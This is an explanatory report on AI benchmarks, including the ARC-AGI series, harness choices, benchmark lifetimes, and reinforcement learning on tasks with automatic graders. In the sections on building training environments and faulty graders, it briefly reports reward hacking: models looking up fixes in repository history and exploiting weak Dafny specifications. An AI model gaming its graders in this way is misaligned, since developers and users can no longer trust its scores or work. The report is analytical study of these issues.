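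Humanity's Last Exam is the only benchmark in the table whose threshold no model has passed. Its designers tested candidate questions on leading models and kept mainly those the models got wrong, so the first scores were below 10%. In June 2026 Anthropic reported 56.8% for Claude Fable 5 without tools and 64.5% with them. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, measured 53% for the same model, which refused 9% of the questions. By November the best score with tools was 74.2%, for Claude Fable 5.2.

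The best models' scores on this test also still differ widely. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools, nearly eight points behind Claude Fable 5.1, although Astra was ahead on FrontierMath Tier 4 and GPQA Diamond. The questions require specialised knowledge from many fields, and better reasoning may help less with facts that a model never learned.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. He wanted a test on which memory and practice would not help. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. This takes no knowledge beyond ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. Every task uses a different rule, so remembering old tasks shouldn't help, and each task has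 too few examples for the statistical learning that worked on other problems.

The first ARC-AGI contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner scored about 20%. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the winner used brute-force search through programs built from hand-written operations, and this approach dominated for three more years. Language models did much worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although developers had made their models far larger in between. The top score rose to 53.5% in the 2024 contest with test-time training, in which the system updates its weights on each new puzzle's examples before answering.

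Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the leaderboard's computing limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. In the announcement, quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet called this a "step-function increase in AI capabilities" and mentioned that OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public training tasks. The model had therefore seen this type of puzzle before, though not the private test tasks.

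ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced a second version in the same format, meant to be easy for people and harder for AI. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. Its tasks combine several rules, apply rules in sequence, or use symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. The designers tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that every task could be solved. An average task takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

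In May 2025 o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* cited the result as an example of slow or non-existent progress on problems that people find easy, which they took as strong evidence against very near-term artificial general intelligence (AGI). The best entry in that year's contest reached 24%. By July 2026 the top score was above 90%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 90.4% for that model. GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November, so o3's low score on the new benchmark had been poor evidence that the weakness would last even eighteen months.

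Contest entries caught up as well, although they have to run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private tasks and that three other teams also passed 85%. A model trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is twelve times what o3 scored in 2025, so specialised training can raise a system's score substantially without general ability.

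The foundation itself believes that frontier models gained from this kind of training. ARC tasks have checkable answers, so a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, verify the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. A new puzzle from the private set may then resemble one the model has practised. As evidence, the foundation cites a reasoning trace in which Gemini 3 wrote "Green (3)", matching ARC's colour code, although it had received grids of plain numbers and a prompt that didn't mention ARC. This shows that Gemini 3 had seen ARC data, probably a lot of it, but not how much the practice raised its score or whether Google had set out to do well on the test.

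### ARC-AGI-3

The third version replaces static puzzles with games. At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action, such as pressing one of five keys or selecting a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers hoped to test exploration and the choice of goals, which ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 don't test because their puzzles include all the relevant information.

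ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are deliberately harder than the public ones and use different mechanics. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models, and the other half are for the contest.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model finishes it in a actions, the model's score for that level is

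$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2 .$$

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third, so a model that completes only the first level, the tutorial, at human speed scores 6.7%. To limit costs, the testers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as a typical human. A model that finished every level just before being stopped would score only about 4%.

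The human baseline of 100% is also set above average human performance. Ten people tried each game, and the designers accepted the game if at least two of them completed every level. The baseline for each level is the number of actions taken by a somewhat better than average performer among those who finished it. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best model score, 0.50%. The next few releases scored no higher, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores this low mean that the models were failing to finish levels, since even slow completion earns more. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and on 24 July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

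### Two harnesses for the same games

The foundation had originally decided to give models as little help as possible. Its harness sent each model the same short prompt and the current frame, and carried the model's replies forward to later turns. The designers chose this approach because an early experiment had shown that a harness could contain human insight into some games that didn't transfer to others. They had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the other games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another, it scored 0.0% both ways.

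In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented a more elaborate example, a harness called Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. Claude Opus 4.8, with Claude Fable 5 taking over on the games where it did badly, scored about 99%. However, these were the easier public games, and Zeng and colleagues kept the higher score whenever they ran a game twice.

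OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) raised a different objection, that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and its short notes about them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning between turns, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material when the history gets too long. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

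Chollet largely accepted the argument. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to any customer. He conceded that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

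ARC Prize has since reported two scores. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the provider adapter, the company's own system preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both sets of results on private games, at several levels of reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it acts):

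| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More effort helped greatly with the standard harness but made no consistent difference with the adapter. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning switched off. The adapter's benefit may therefore come more from keeping a good record of the game than from preserving long private reasoning.

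Constantin's title is only half right. She is right that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses, but with the standard harness alone, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in less than two months. With reasoning retained, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%, and that was on the easier public games. The model had improved a lot, and the adapter let it use the improvement. The adapter score is the better guide to what a deployed product can do, since customers get those settings too, while the standard score is more useful for comparing companies. We can't tell from either score whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games.

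By November, whether the benchmark was saturated depended on the harness. ARC Prize's results page lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%. Faisal reports standard-harness scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 (Mowshowitz had reported 79%), 70.3% for GPT-6.2 and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. On the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2, and the three models' scores span more than 30 points.

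Smaller models are still far behind on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 57.5% and 0.42%. The best contest entry, again running offline, reached 72.56%, so the grand prize of $700,000 remains unclaimed. The foundation plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027 and, according to Faisal, wants it to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

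### Counting the benchmarks that are still unsolved

The first version of ARC-AGI lasted 61 months, the second at most 16, and the third 5. Many people see the same pattern in other benchmarks. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index on evaluations "intended to be challenging for years" that models saturated in months. It also cites the co-founder of a security company, who said that its agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks.

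Lists of beaten benchmarks are a biased sample because they leave out the unbeaten ones. The bias is worst for recent releases. A benchmark released a year ago can appear on such a list only if it lasted less than a year, so recent entries will have short lifetimes even if benchmarks are not being beaten any faster. Statisticians call the lifetime of an unbeaten benchmark right-censored, meaning that it is known to be longer than the benchmark's present age, but not how much longer. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends and some of the patients are still alive.

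Suppose five benchmarks had lifetimes of 10, 14, 20+, 24 and 30+ months, where a plus sign means the benchmark is still unsolved. The three solved benchmarks lasted 16 months on average, but that figure is too low as an average for all five because it leaves out the two unsolved ones, which have both already lasted longer. Counting those two as if they had ended today raises the average to 19.6 months, which is still too low.

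The Kaplan–Meier method uses the censored cases for as long as they were under observation. At each age when a benchmark falls, it takes the number n that had survived until then and the number d that fell, and multiplies the results:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right) .$$

Here Ŝ(t) is the estimated share of benchmarks that survive beyond age t.

| Age (months) | Unsolved until then | Solved at this age | Estimated share surviving |
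|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 14 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 |
| 20 | 3 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 24 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 × 1/2 = 0.30 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

One benchmark leaves the sample at 20 months, still unsolved. This doesn't change the estimated share of benchmarks that remain unsolved, but it leaves only two in the sample, so the estimate halves when one of them is solved at 24 months. The median is the first age at which the estimated share falls to 0.5 or below, which is 24 months, or 1.5 times the average for the solved benchmarks. With only five benchmarks, the estimate is very rough. The standard error of the 0.60 estimate at 14 months is about 0.22.

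The method assumes that censored benchmarks are as likely to become saturated later as others of the same age. This is often false. When developers stop reporting a test because their models have nearly solved it, its data end just before it would have become saturated, and the estimated lifetimes are too long. A test that few people try can also stay unsolved for years without being hard.

### Are lifetimes getting shorter?

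The seven benchmarks in the table released before 2023 have a median lifetime of 34 months. For the eight released since then, the Kaplan–Meier median is about 15 months. The older benchmark lasted longer in at least 41 of the 56 possible pairings of an older benchmark with a newer one, compared with an expected 28 if lifetimes had not changed. This suggests that lifetimes have shortened, but with so few benchmarks the difference is near the limit of what chance could produce. The fifteen benchmarks are also in the table because they are well known, so they are not a random sample.

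Two reasonable changes also shrink the difference. If the threshold for GPQA Diamond were 90%, its lifetime would be 24 months instead of 10. If only the standard harness counted, ARC-AGI-3 would still be unsolved after eight months. Together, these changes raise the newer group's median from about 15 months to 22. Some benchmarks also had short lifetimes before anyone had released a reasoning model. GLUE lasted 14 months and GSM8K lasted 17.

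Designers also choose how hard to make a test, and this affects its lifetime as much as the speed of progress does. Suppose that ability can be put on a single scale and that the best models gain v units a year. A test that requires ability D, released when the best models are at C, will last

$$L = \frac{D - C}{v}$$

years. If models gain 10 units a year, a test pitched 30 units ahead of them lasts three years, and one pitched 10 units ahead lasts one. A series of ever shorter lifetimes could therefore mean that v has grown, or only that designers have been aiming closer.

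Benchmark designers have reasons to set tests only slightly beyond what current models can do. Developers can't use a test on which every model scores zero to learn which of their changes are working, and a designer who wants people to use a benchmark needs some of them to make progress on it soon. The ARC Prize Foundation describes its goal as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and people, which it calls a moving target that requires new versions as models improve. Its rule that untrained people must be able to solve every game also limits how hard a game can be.

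Scores at release have fallen from about 70 on GLUE and SuperGLUE to below 10% on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-3. But a score near zero doesn't show how much progress models still need to make. Models at 0.5% may be many years away from 50%, or one good idea away, as they seem to have been on ARC-AGI-3. So even if newer benchmarks start with lower scores and saturate sooner, progress hasn't necessarily sped up.

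Selecting questions that models get wrong makes the opening score lower still. A model with a 10% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly will get about 100 right. If the designers remove those, the model's score on the remaining 900 is zero, but it will get about 90 of them right on a second try. Some of the first gains on a benchmark like Humanity's Last Exam could therefore occur without any improvement in the models.

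### How much of the change is due to reinforcement learning?

Sorting benchmarks by release date is a poor way to tell whether reinforcement learning shortened their lifetimes, because several were released before it arrived and saturated afterward. MATH is in the older group, and its 42 months make that group seem to last longer. But GPT-4o still scored only 60.3% on it in 2024, while o1, which was trained by reinforcement learning, reached 94.8%. ARC-AGI-1 had lasted 58 months when OpenAI announced o1, and was saturated three months later.

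A better comparison splits each benchmark's lifetime at September 2024, when o1 was released, and counts benchmark-months, meaning one for each month a benchmark stays unsolved. Before o1, the benchmarks in the table totalled about 240 benchmark-months and five were solved, or one per 48 benchmark-months. From o1 onwards, they totalled about 112 and nine were solved, or one per 12. The nine include MATH and GPQA Diamond because o1 itself solved them. By this measure, benchmarks have been solved about four times as fast since o1.

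The timing fits reinforcement learning, but much else changed in the same period. Developers spent more on every stage of training, let models think for longer before answering, built better harnesses and released models more often. They also focused more on the tests. The first ARC contest offered $20,000, while in 2026 the organisers awarded nearly $1 million and 8,466 teams took part. ARC-AGI-1 may have lasted five years partly because few people were trying very hard to beat it.

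The history of ARC-AGI contains some evidence on each side. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, even the newest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 if they had to answer without reasoning first. So larger models and more pretraining were not enough. Reasoning models did better, which could be due to their training, the extra computation they use when answering, or the two together, since reinforcement learning teaches a model to use that computation well.

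But test-time training had already reached 53.5% on the same benchmark without a large reasoning model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open Qwen model that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the contest's public leaderboards. The system uses several agents to write and test programs, keeps notes in files, and compresses the model to fit on modest hardware. Only one of the submissions chosen for each contest used weights trained by reinforcement learning, and Frieder credits the results to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

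To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, an experiment has to hold the base model, the harness and the benchmark fixed. DeepSeek's training run for R1-Zero came close, but the answer limit changed. Leaderboard dates can't isolate the effect because every new model differs from the last in several ways.

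## Why can a task with an automatic grader be trained on directly?

The grader that scores a benchmark can also supply the rewards for training. A developer who wants a higher score can therefore collect more tasks of the same kind and train the model on them. The developer doesn't need to write good answers or know how to solve the tasks, provided the model sometimes succeeds on its own.

### The verifier's law

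Some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku takes a long time to fill in, but anyone can quickly check a finished grid. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei (2025) points out that preparation can widen this gap. With an answer key, checking the final answer to a competition problem is trivial. Reading code for mistakes is tedious, but a good set of tests finds most of them in seconds. Once someone has written the key or the tests, a computer can use them millions of times.

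Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Wei lists five conditions that make training easier:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Fast checking:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Checking at scale:** a computer can check many solutions at once.
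- **Low noise:** the verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- **Graded reward:** the check can rank solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

When all five conditions hold, a model can go through many training updates and learn a lot from each. According to Wei, almost all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four. Most fail the fifth because they mark each answer only as right or wrong, but Wei notes that averaging over many examples turns those marks into a graded score. Averaging doesn't help with a problem the model never solves, because every attempt scores zero. For example, a grader can instantly check proposed factors of a very large number by multiplying them, but a near miss scores zero and provides no information about where to look next.

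Wei's main evidence is that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. But Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, so the evidence can't establish that models solved the others because they were easy to check. The law is also hard to refute, because its defenders can always describe a checkable task that models keep failing as impossible or not solved yet. It is most useful as a rule of thumb for which tasks will be easy to train models on.

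Wei's favourite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It handles problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1. People want the solution itself, so it doesn't matter if the system becomes good at only this one problem. Benchmark problems, however, already have known answers, and people care about the score only as a sign of how well the system does other tasks.

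### Why a grader was not enough before language models

Games have kept score automatically for decades, yet reinforcement learning on games did not produce general agents. In *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao (2025) recalls that OpenAI built Gym, a standard set of environments for games, and then tried to turn the internet and the computer into a game with World of Bits and Universe. Reinforcement learning worked for the video game Dota and for robotic hands, but it never came close to solving web navigation, and an agent trained in one domain did not work in another. In 2019 Yao trained GPT-2, an early language model, to play text adventures. The model needed millions of steps to improve at a single game, and the skill didn't carry over to new ones.

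Yao's explanation is that these agents lacked prior knowledge. Pretraining on text later supplied it, and letting the model reason in words before acting allowed it to apply that knowledge to unfamiliar situations. Once both were in place, Yao thinks, the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm hardly mattered. A method that researchers invent for one task might improve the score by 5%, while OpenAI's next reasoning model improves it by 30% without aiming at that task. (Yao gives these figures as an illustration.)

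Yao concludes from this that models will solve harder benchmarks sooner and sooner, and that deciding what to measure now matters more than finding new ways to train. Yao singles out two habits of benchmark designers. They have the model work alone from start to finish, because involving a person would make grading slow and expensive. They also treat every task as independent and average the results, whereas a software engineer at Google gets better at a codebase the longer she works on it. Both habits make the tasks convenient to train on as well as to run as benchmarks.

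But changing the format may not be enough. The levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game depend on one another, yet that benchmark lasted only five months on the more generous of its two harnesses. Its grader was automatic, and developers could make similar games.

### Turning a benchmark's format into training tasks

A developer can prepare for a benchmark without touching its test items. For a test of software repair such as SWE-Bench Pro, the work has five steps:

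1. **Collect similar tasks.** Public code repositories contain the history of every change. The developer looks for changes that fixed a bug or added a feature and came with tests, and leaves out the codebases that the benchmark uses.
2. **Build the starting state.** This is a packaged copy of the code from just before the change.
3. **Write the grader.** The tests that came with the change can often serve, perhaps with additions.
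4. **Check both ends.** Some of the tests must fail on the starting state, or the model would earn a reward for doing nothing. All of them must pass on the reference solution, or the model might lose the reward for correct work.
5. **Try it on a model.** The developer looks at how often the model succeeds and whether it cheats.

Cheating, or reward hacking, is the hardest problem to remove. A researcher told Barber and Denain that a model may look up the fix in the repository's later history if that history is left in the package. The people they interviewed named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said that a grader takes "many many iterations" to get right. If the success rate on a task is zero, the task may be impossible. One way to check is to have a second person try to solve it without seeing the answer.

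*UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026) describes a largely automated version of this process for operating a desktop computer. The instructions come from four sources: existing collections of everyday computer tasks, small steps on which earlier attempts failed, real documents and websites, and lists of what each application can do. The system then installs the applications and files, runs a model on the task and discards invalid attempts. For reinforcement learning, a program inspects the final state of the machine and returns 1 or 0. Short tasks in a single application are the easiest to make, so the system tends to produce too many of them. To correct this, it keeps a tree of skills and makes more tasks for the skills that have too few.

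The resulting 27-billion-parameter model scored 77.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld. On the team's own benchmark of 100 long office tasks, it scored 41.0%, compared with 23.3% for the Qwen model it started from. The team used both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so these scores don't show how much practice with a grader contributed.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran a smaller experiment that comes closer to isolating it. GPQA's main set has 448 questions, including the 198 in GPQA Diamond. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the other 250 and tested it on Diamond. Its score rose from 54.0% to 60.0%, a gain of about twelve questions. This was a single run and they report its best checkpoint, so luck may account for some of the gain.

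The same model improved much more on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. After training on 374 problems, its average score on 90 others rose from 0.487 to 0.884, where 1 means passing every test. A run took about 64 GPU-hours, which a university laboratory could manage. Part of this gain may be superficial, because the grader penalised answers that didn't put the code in a marked block, and the model could learn that format without becoming a better programmer.

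### The supply and price of environments

Mathematics and code came first because their graders already existed. By the time of Barber and Denain's interviews, demand was growing fastest for office tasks, such as filing an expense report or updating customer records. The tasks run in imitations of commercial software such as Slack, Excel or a Bloomberg terminal. Specialised startups build many of these environments. Older data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge and Turing have also entered the market, and the AI companies make some themselves.

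Most of the interviewees' estimates for a single task fell between $200 and $2,000, though complex software engineering tasks could in rare cases reach $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack about $300,000. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much. At $200 to $2,000 per task, a private training set as large as SWE-Bench Pro (1,865 problems) would cost roughly $370,000 to $3.7 million. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

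Computing is still the larger expense. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated that training on one task uses $480 of computing per run, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. If the developer uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. They argued that spending that much on computing makes little sense for a task that cost $100, and predicted in August 2025 that developers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

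The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. Erdil and colleagues use 64 answers per question and attribute that number to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reports using 16 for R1-Zero, which would lower the total to $600. The length of 500,000 tokens was a forecast, about five times what they were seeing at the time. Erdil and colleagues work for Mechanize, which sells environments and would benefit from higher prices. Barber and Denain's interviewees later gave a range that is mostly below the prediction. In a conversation that Mechanize published, one speaker says that AI companies pay less for a training task than for a test case, because training uses up many more tasks and tolerates more noise.

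Suppliers of environments grew quickly in 2026. Fortune (2026) covered one, Deeptune, in March. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that another, Bespoke Labs, had raised $40 million. In September, Snorkel AI (2026) announced that it had raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Its annualised revenue had grown from about $20 million to more than $350 million in a year, according to 張 (2026) in *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元*. Snorkel also sells ordinary datasets, so only part of that revenue comes from environments.

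### Why scores stay flat and then jump

A model can practise on a task only if it sometimes succeeds, because in GRPO a group of attempts with identical rewards contributes nothing to the update. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^{G} - (1-p)^{G} .$$

| Success rate per attempt | Mixed groups, 16 attempts | Mixed groups, 64 attempts |
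|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, a developer using groups of 16 has to generate about 1,000 attempts for each group the model can learn from. At 10%, about 20 attempts are enough. This fits what buyers ask for, as several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

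A simple model shows what this does to the learning curve. Suppose training adjusts a single number θ, which determines the success rate through

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}} .$$

In a large group the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). A success therefore has an advantage of (1−p)/√(p(1−p)), and a failure has an advantage of −p/√(p(1−p)). Raising θ slightly increases the log-probability of a success in proportion to 1−p and decreases that of a failure in proportion to p. The average update multiplies, for each outcome, its probability, its advantage and its sensitivity to θ:

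$$p\cdot\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\cdot(1-p)\;+\;(1-p)\cdot\frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\cdot(-p)\;=\;\sqrt{p(1-p)} .$$

If η is the learning rate, then

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \eta\sqrt{p(1-p)}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,[\,p(1-p)\,]^{3/2} .$$

The success rate rises about 127 times as fast at 50% as at 1%. Integrating the second equation gives the time needed to get from p₁ to p₂:

$$t = \frac{2}{\eta}\left[\frac{2p-1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right]_{p_1}^{p_2} .$$

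| Change in success rate | Training time |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 43.5/η |
| 1% to 10% | 14.4/η |
| 10% to 90% | 10.7/η |
| 90% to 99% | 14.4/η |

The model takes 57.9/η to go from a 0.1% success rate to 10%, and an observer would see almost no progress during that time. It then gains 80 points in less than a fifth of that time. Real plateaus should be even longer, because the derivation assumes large groups of attempts. With groups of 16, the average update is about 85% of the formula's value at a success rate of 10%, but only 37% at 1% and 12% at 0.1%.

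All-or-nothing scoring of long tasks produces the same shape. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step half the time, it completes the task about 0.1% of the time. Raising its success rate per step to 80% brings the score only to 11%, but raising it to 95% brings the score to 60%. A developer can avoid the plateau in training by giving partial credit. With one point per completed step, sixteen attempts will almost never earn identical rewards, even if none of them finishes the task. Verma recommends supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and then partial credit if the reward stays at zero.

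The one-parameter model leaves out a lot, above all transfer between tasks. It treats each task as if the model learned it alone, whereas practice on a task with a 30% success rate can raise the success rate on a similar one from near zero. Developers count on this. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks at 0%, 5% and 30%, because the first group becomes learnable after some training, and dropping tasks once they reach about 70%. (At 70%, nearly every group of 16 is still mixed, so the likely reason for dropping them is that harder tasks have more left to teach.)

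Transfer matters even more for the benchmark itself, because if developers keep its test items out of training, all of the improvement on them has to come from practice on other tasks. A benchmark score also averages over tasks of different difficulty, which start improving quickly at different times, so it should rise more smoothly than the curve for any one task. But leaderboards show only released models, so months of training may appear as a single jump. The model explains why a long plateau can end suddenly, but predicting when would require knowing the starting success rate, η and the amount of transfer.

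### Graders that make mistakes

Low noise is one of Wei's five conditions, but training can survive a surprising number of random errors. Plesner and colleagues deliberately corrupted the grader in their Python experiments. In the main series, they inverted every verdict in a group with probability q, so that passes became failures and failures became passes. Inverting all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so the average advantage becomes

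$$(1-q)A + q(-A) = (1-2q)A .$$

With 20% of groups inverted, the model still receives 60% of the original signal on average, and it points in the right direction.

The results agree with this. With a clean grader, the model averaged 0.890 over two late evaluations. With grader error rates of up to 20%, the average stayed within one percentage point of the clean result, and at 30% it was two points lower. At 40%, it fell substantially. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so a moderate loss remains possible. All three researchers work for Handshake AI, which also sells environments and would benefit if imperfect graders were good enough.

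Grading errors did more harm when they differed within a group of answers than when they affected the whole group. The best score was 0.900 with the clean grader and 0.891 when Plesner and colleagues inverted the verdicts on 10% of whole groups. It was 0.864 when they inverted the verdicts on 10% of individual answers, and 0.854 when they inverted 10% of individual test results. Most of these comparisons rest on only a few runs, but the difference has a plausible explanation. If all sixteen answers in a group are wrong and the grader accepts one by mistake, that answer has an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.26, so the update strongly favours a wrong answer.

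Random grading errors matter most on hard tasks. The model in these experiments started with an average score of 0.487, so most of the answers that a slightly faulty grader accepted were good. If a model succeeds 1% of the time and the grader misjudges 5% of both correct and incorrect answers, only about 16% of the accepted answers are correct. Random errors still cancel out over enough attempts, because they don't favour any particular wrong answer, but training will need many more attempts.

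A grader's systematic mistakes don't cancel out, because the model can learn to trigger them. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier can prove that a program meets its specification. The rate of verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan then found that the models were exploiting weak specifications. (For example, an empty list satisfies a specification that requires only a sorted list.) After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model respond to the verifier's messages over several turns, the rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and the training method both changed. In the first run, the verifier had correctly proved that the programs met their specifications, but the weak specifications didn't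 capture what their writers wanted.

For much professional work, nobody can write a complete specification or set of tests. Developers then often use a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model applies to each answer. A rubric for a legal memo might ask whether the memo cites the relevant statute, states the filing deadline and avoids invented cases. If c<sub>j</sub> is 1 when the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w<sub>j</sub> is the weight of that criterion, a typical reward is

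$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j} .$$

A judge can give partial credit, so it meets Wei's condition of a graded reward better than a simple pass or fail. It can also assess qualities that tests miss. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions pass the unit tests, but some make better engineering choices than others. However, a judge's scores are noisier, because it can misread an answer or respond to irrelevant features such as the phrasing of its instructions.

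Plesner and colleagues tested a method similar to rubric grading. Instead of running the tests, they had a language model read the code and predict whether it would pass each one, and they used the average of these predictions as the reward. The model being trained started at 0.487. Its best score was 0.900 when the tests were actually run, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, so the larger judge produced about 93% of the improvement that real tests did and the smaller one about half. Each figure comes from a single run. Whether code passes a test is also a matter of fact, and Plesner and colleagues caution that judges may make different kinds of errors when they apply rubrics in other fields. The researchers could measure the judge's errors by running the tests, whereas a developer training a model to write legal memos would have to pay lawyers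 to grade a sample.

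## Does reinforcement learning add new ability, and can it keep scaling?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. In the small open models that researchers can study closely, most of the gain appears to be in reliability. Greater reliability alone can saturate many benchmarks, because a model that succeeds once in fifty attempts has a pass@1 of only 2% and could score much higher by succeeding consistently. How far the gains can go also depends on computing power. Developers began by using very little of it for reinforcement learning and have been increasing the amount about tenfold at a time.

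### Base models with hundreds of attempts

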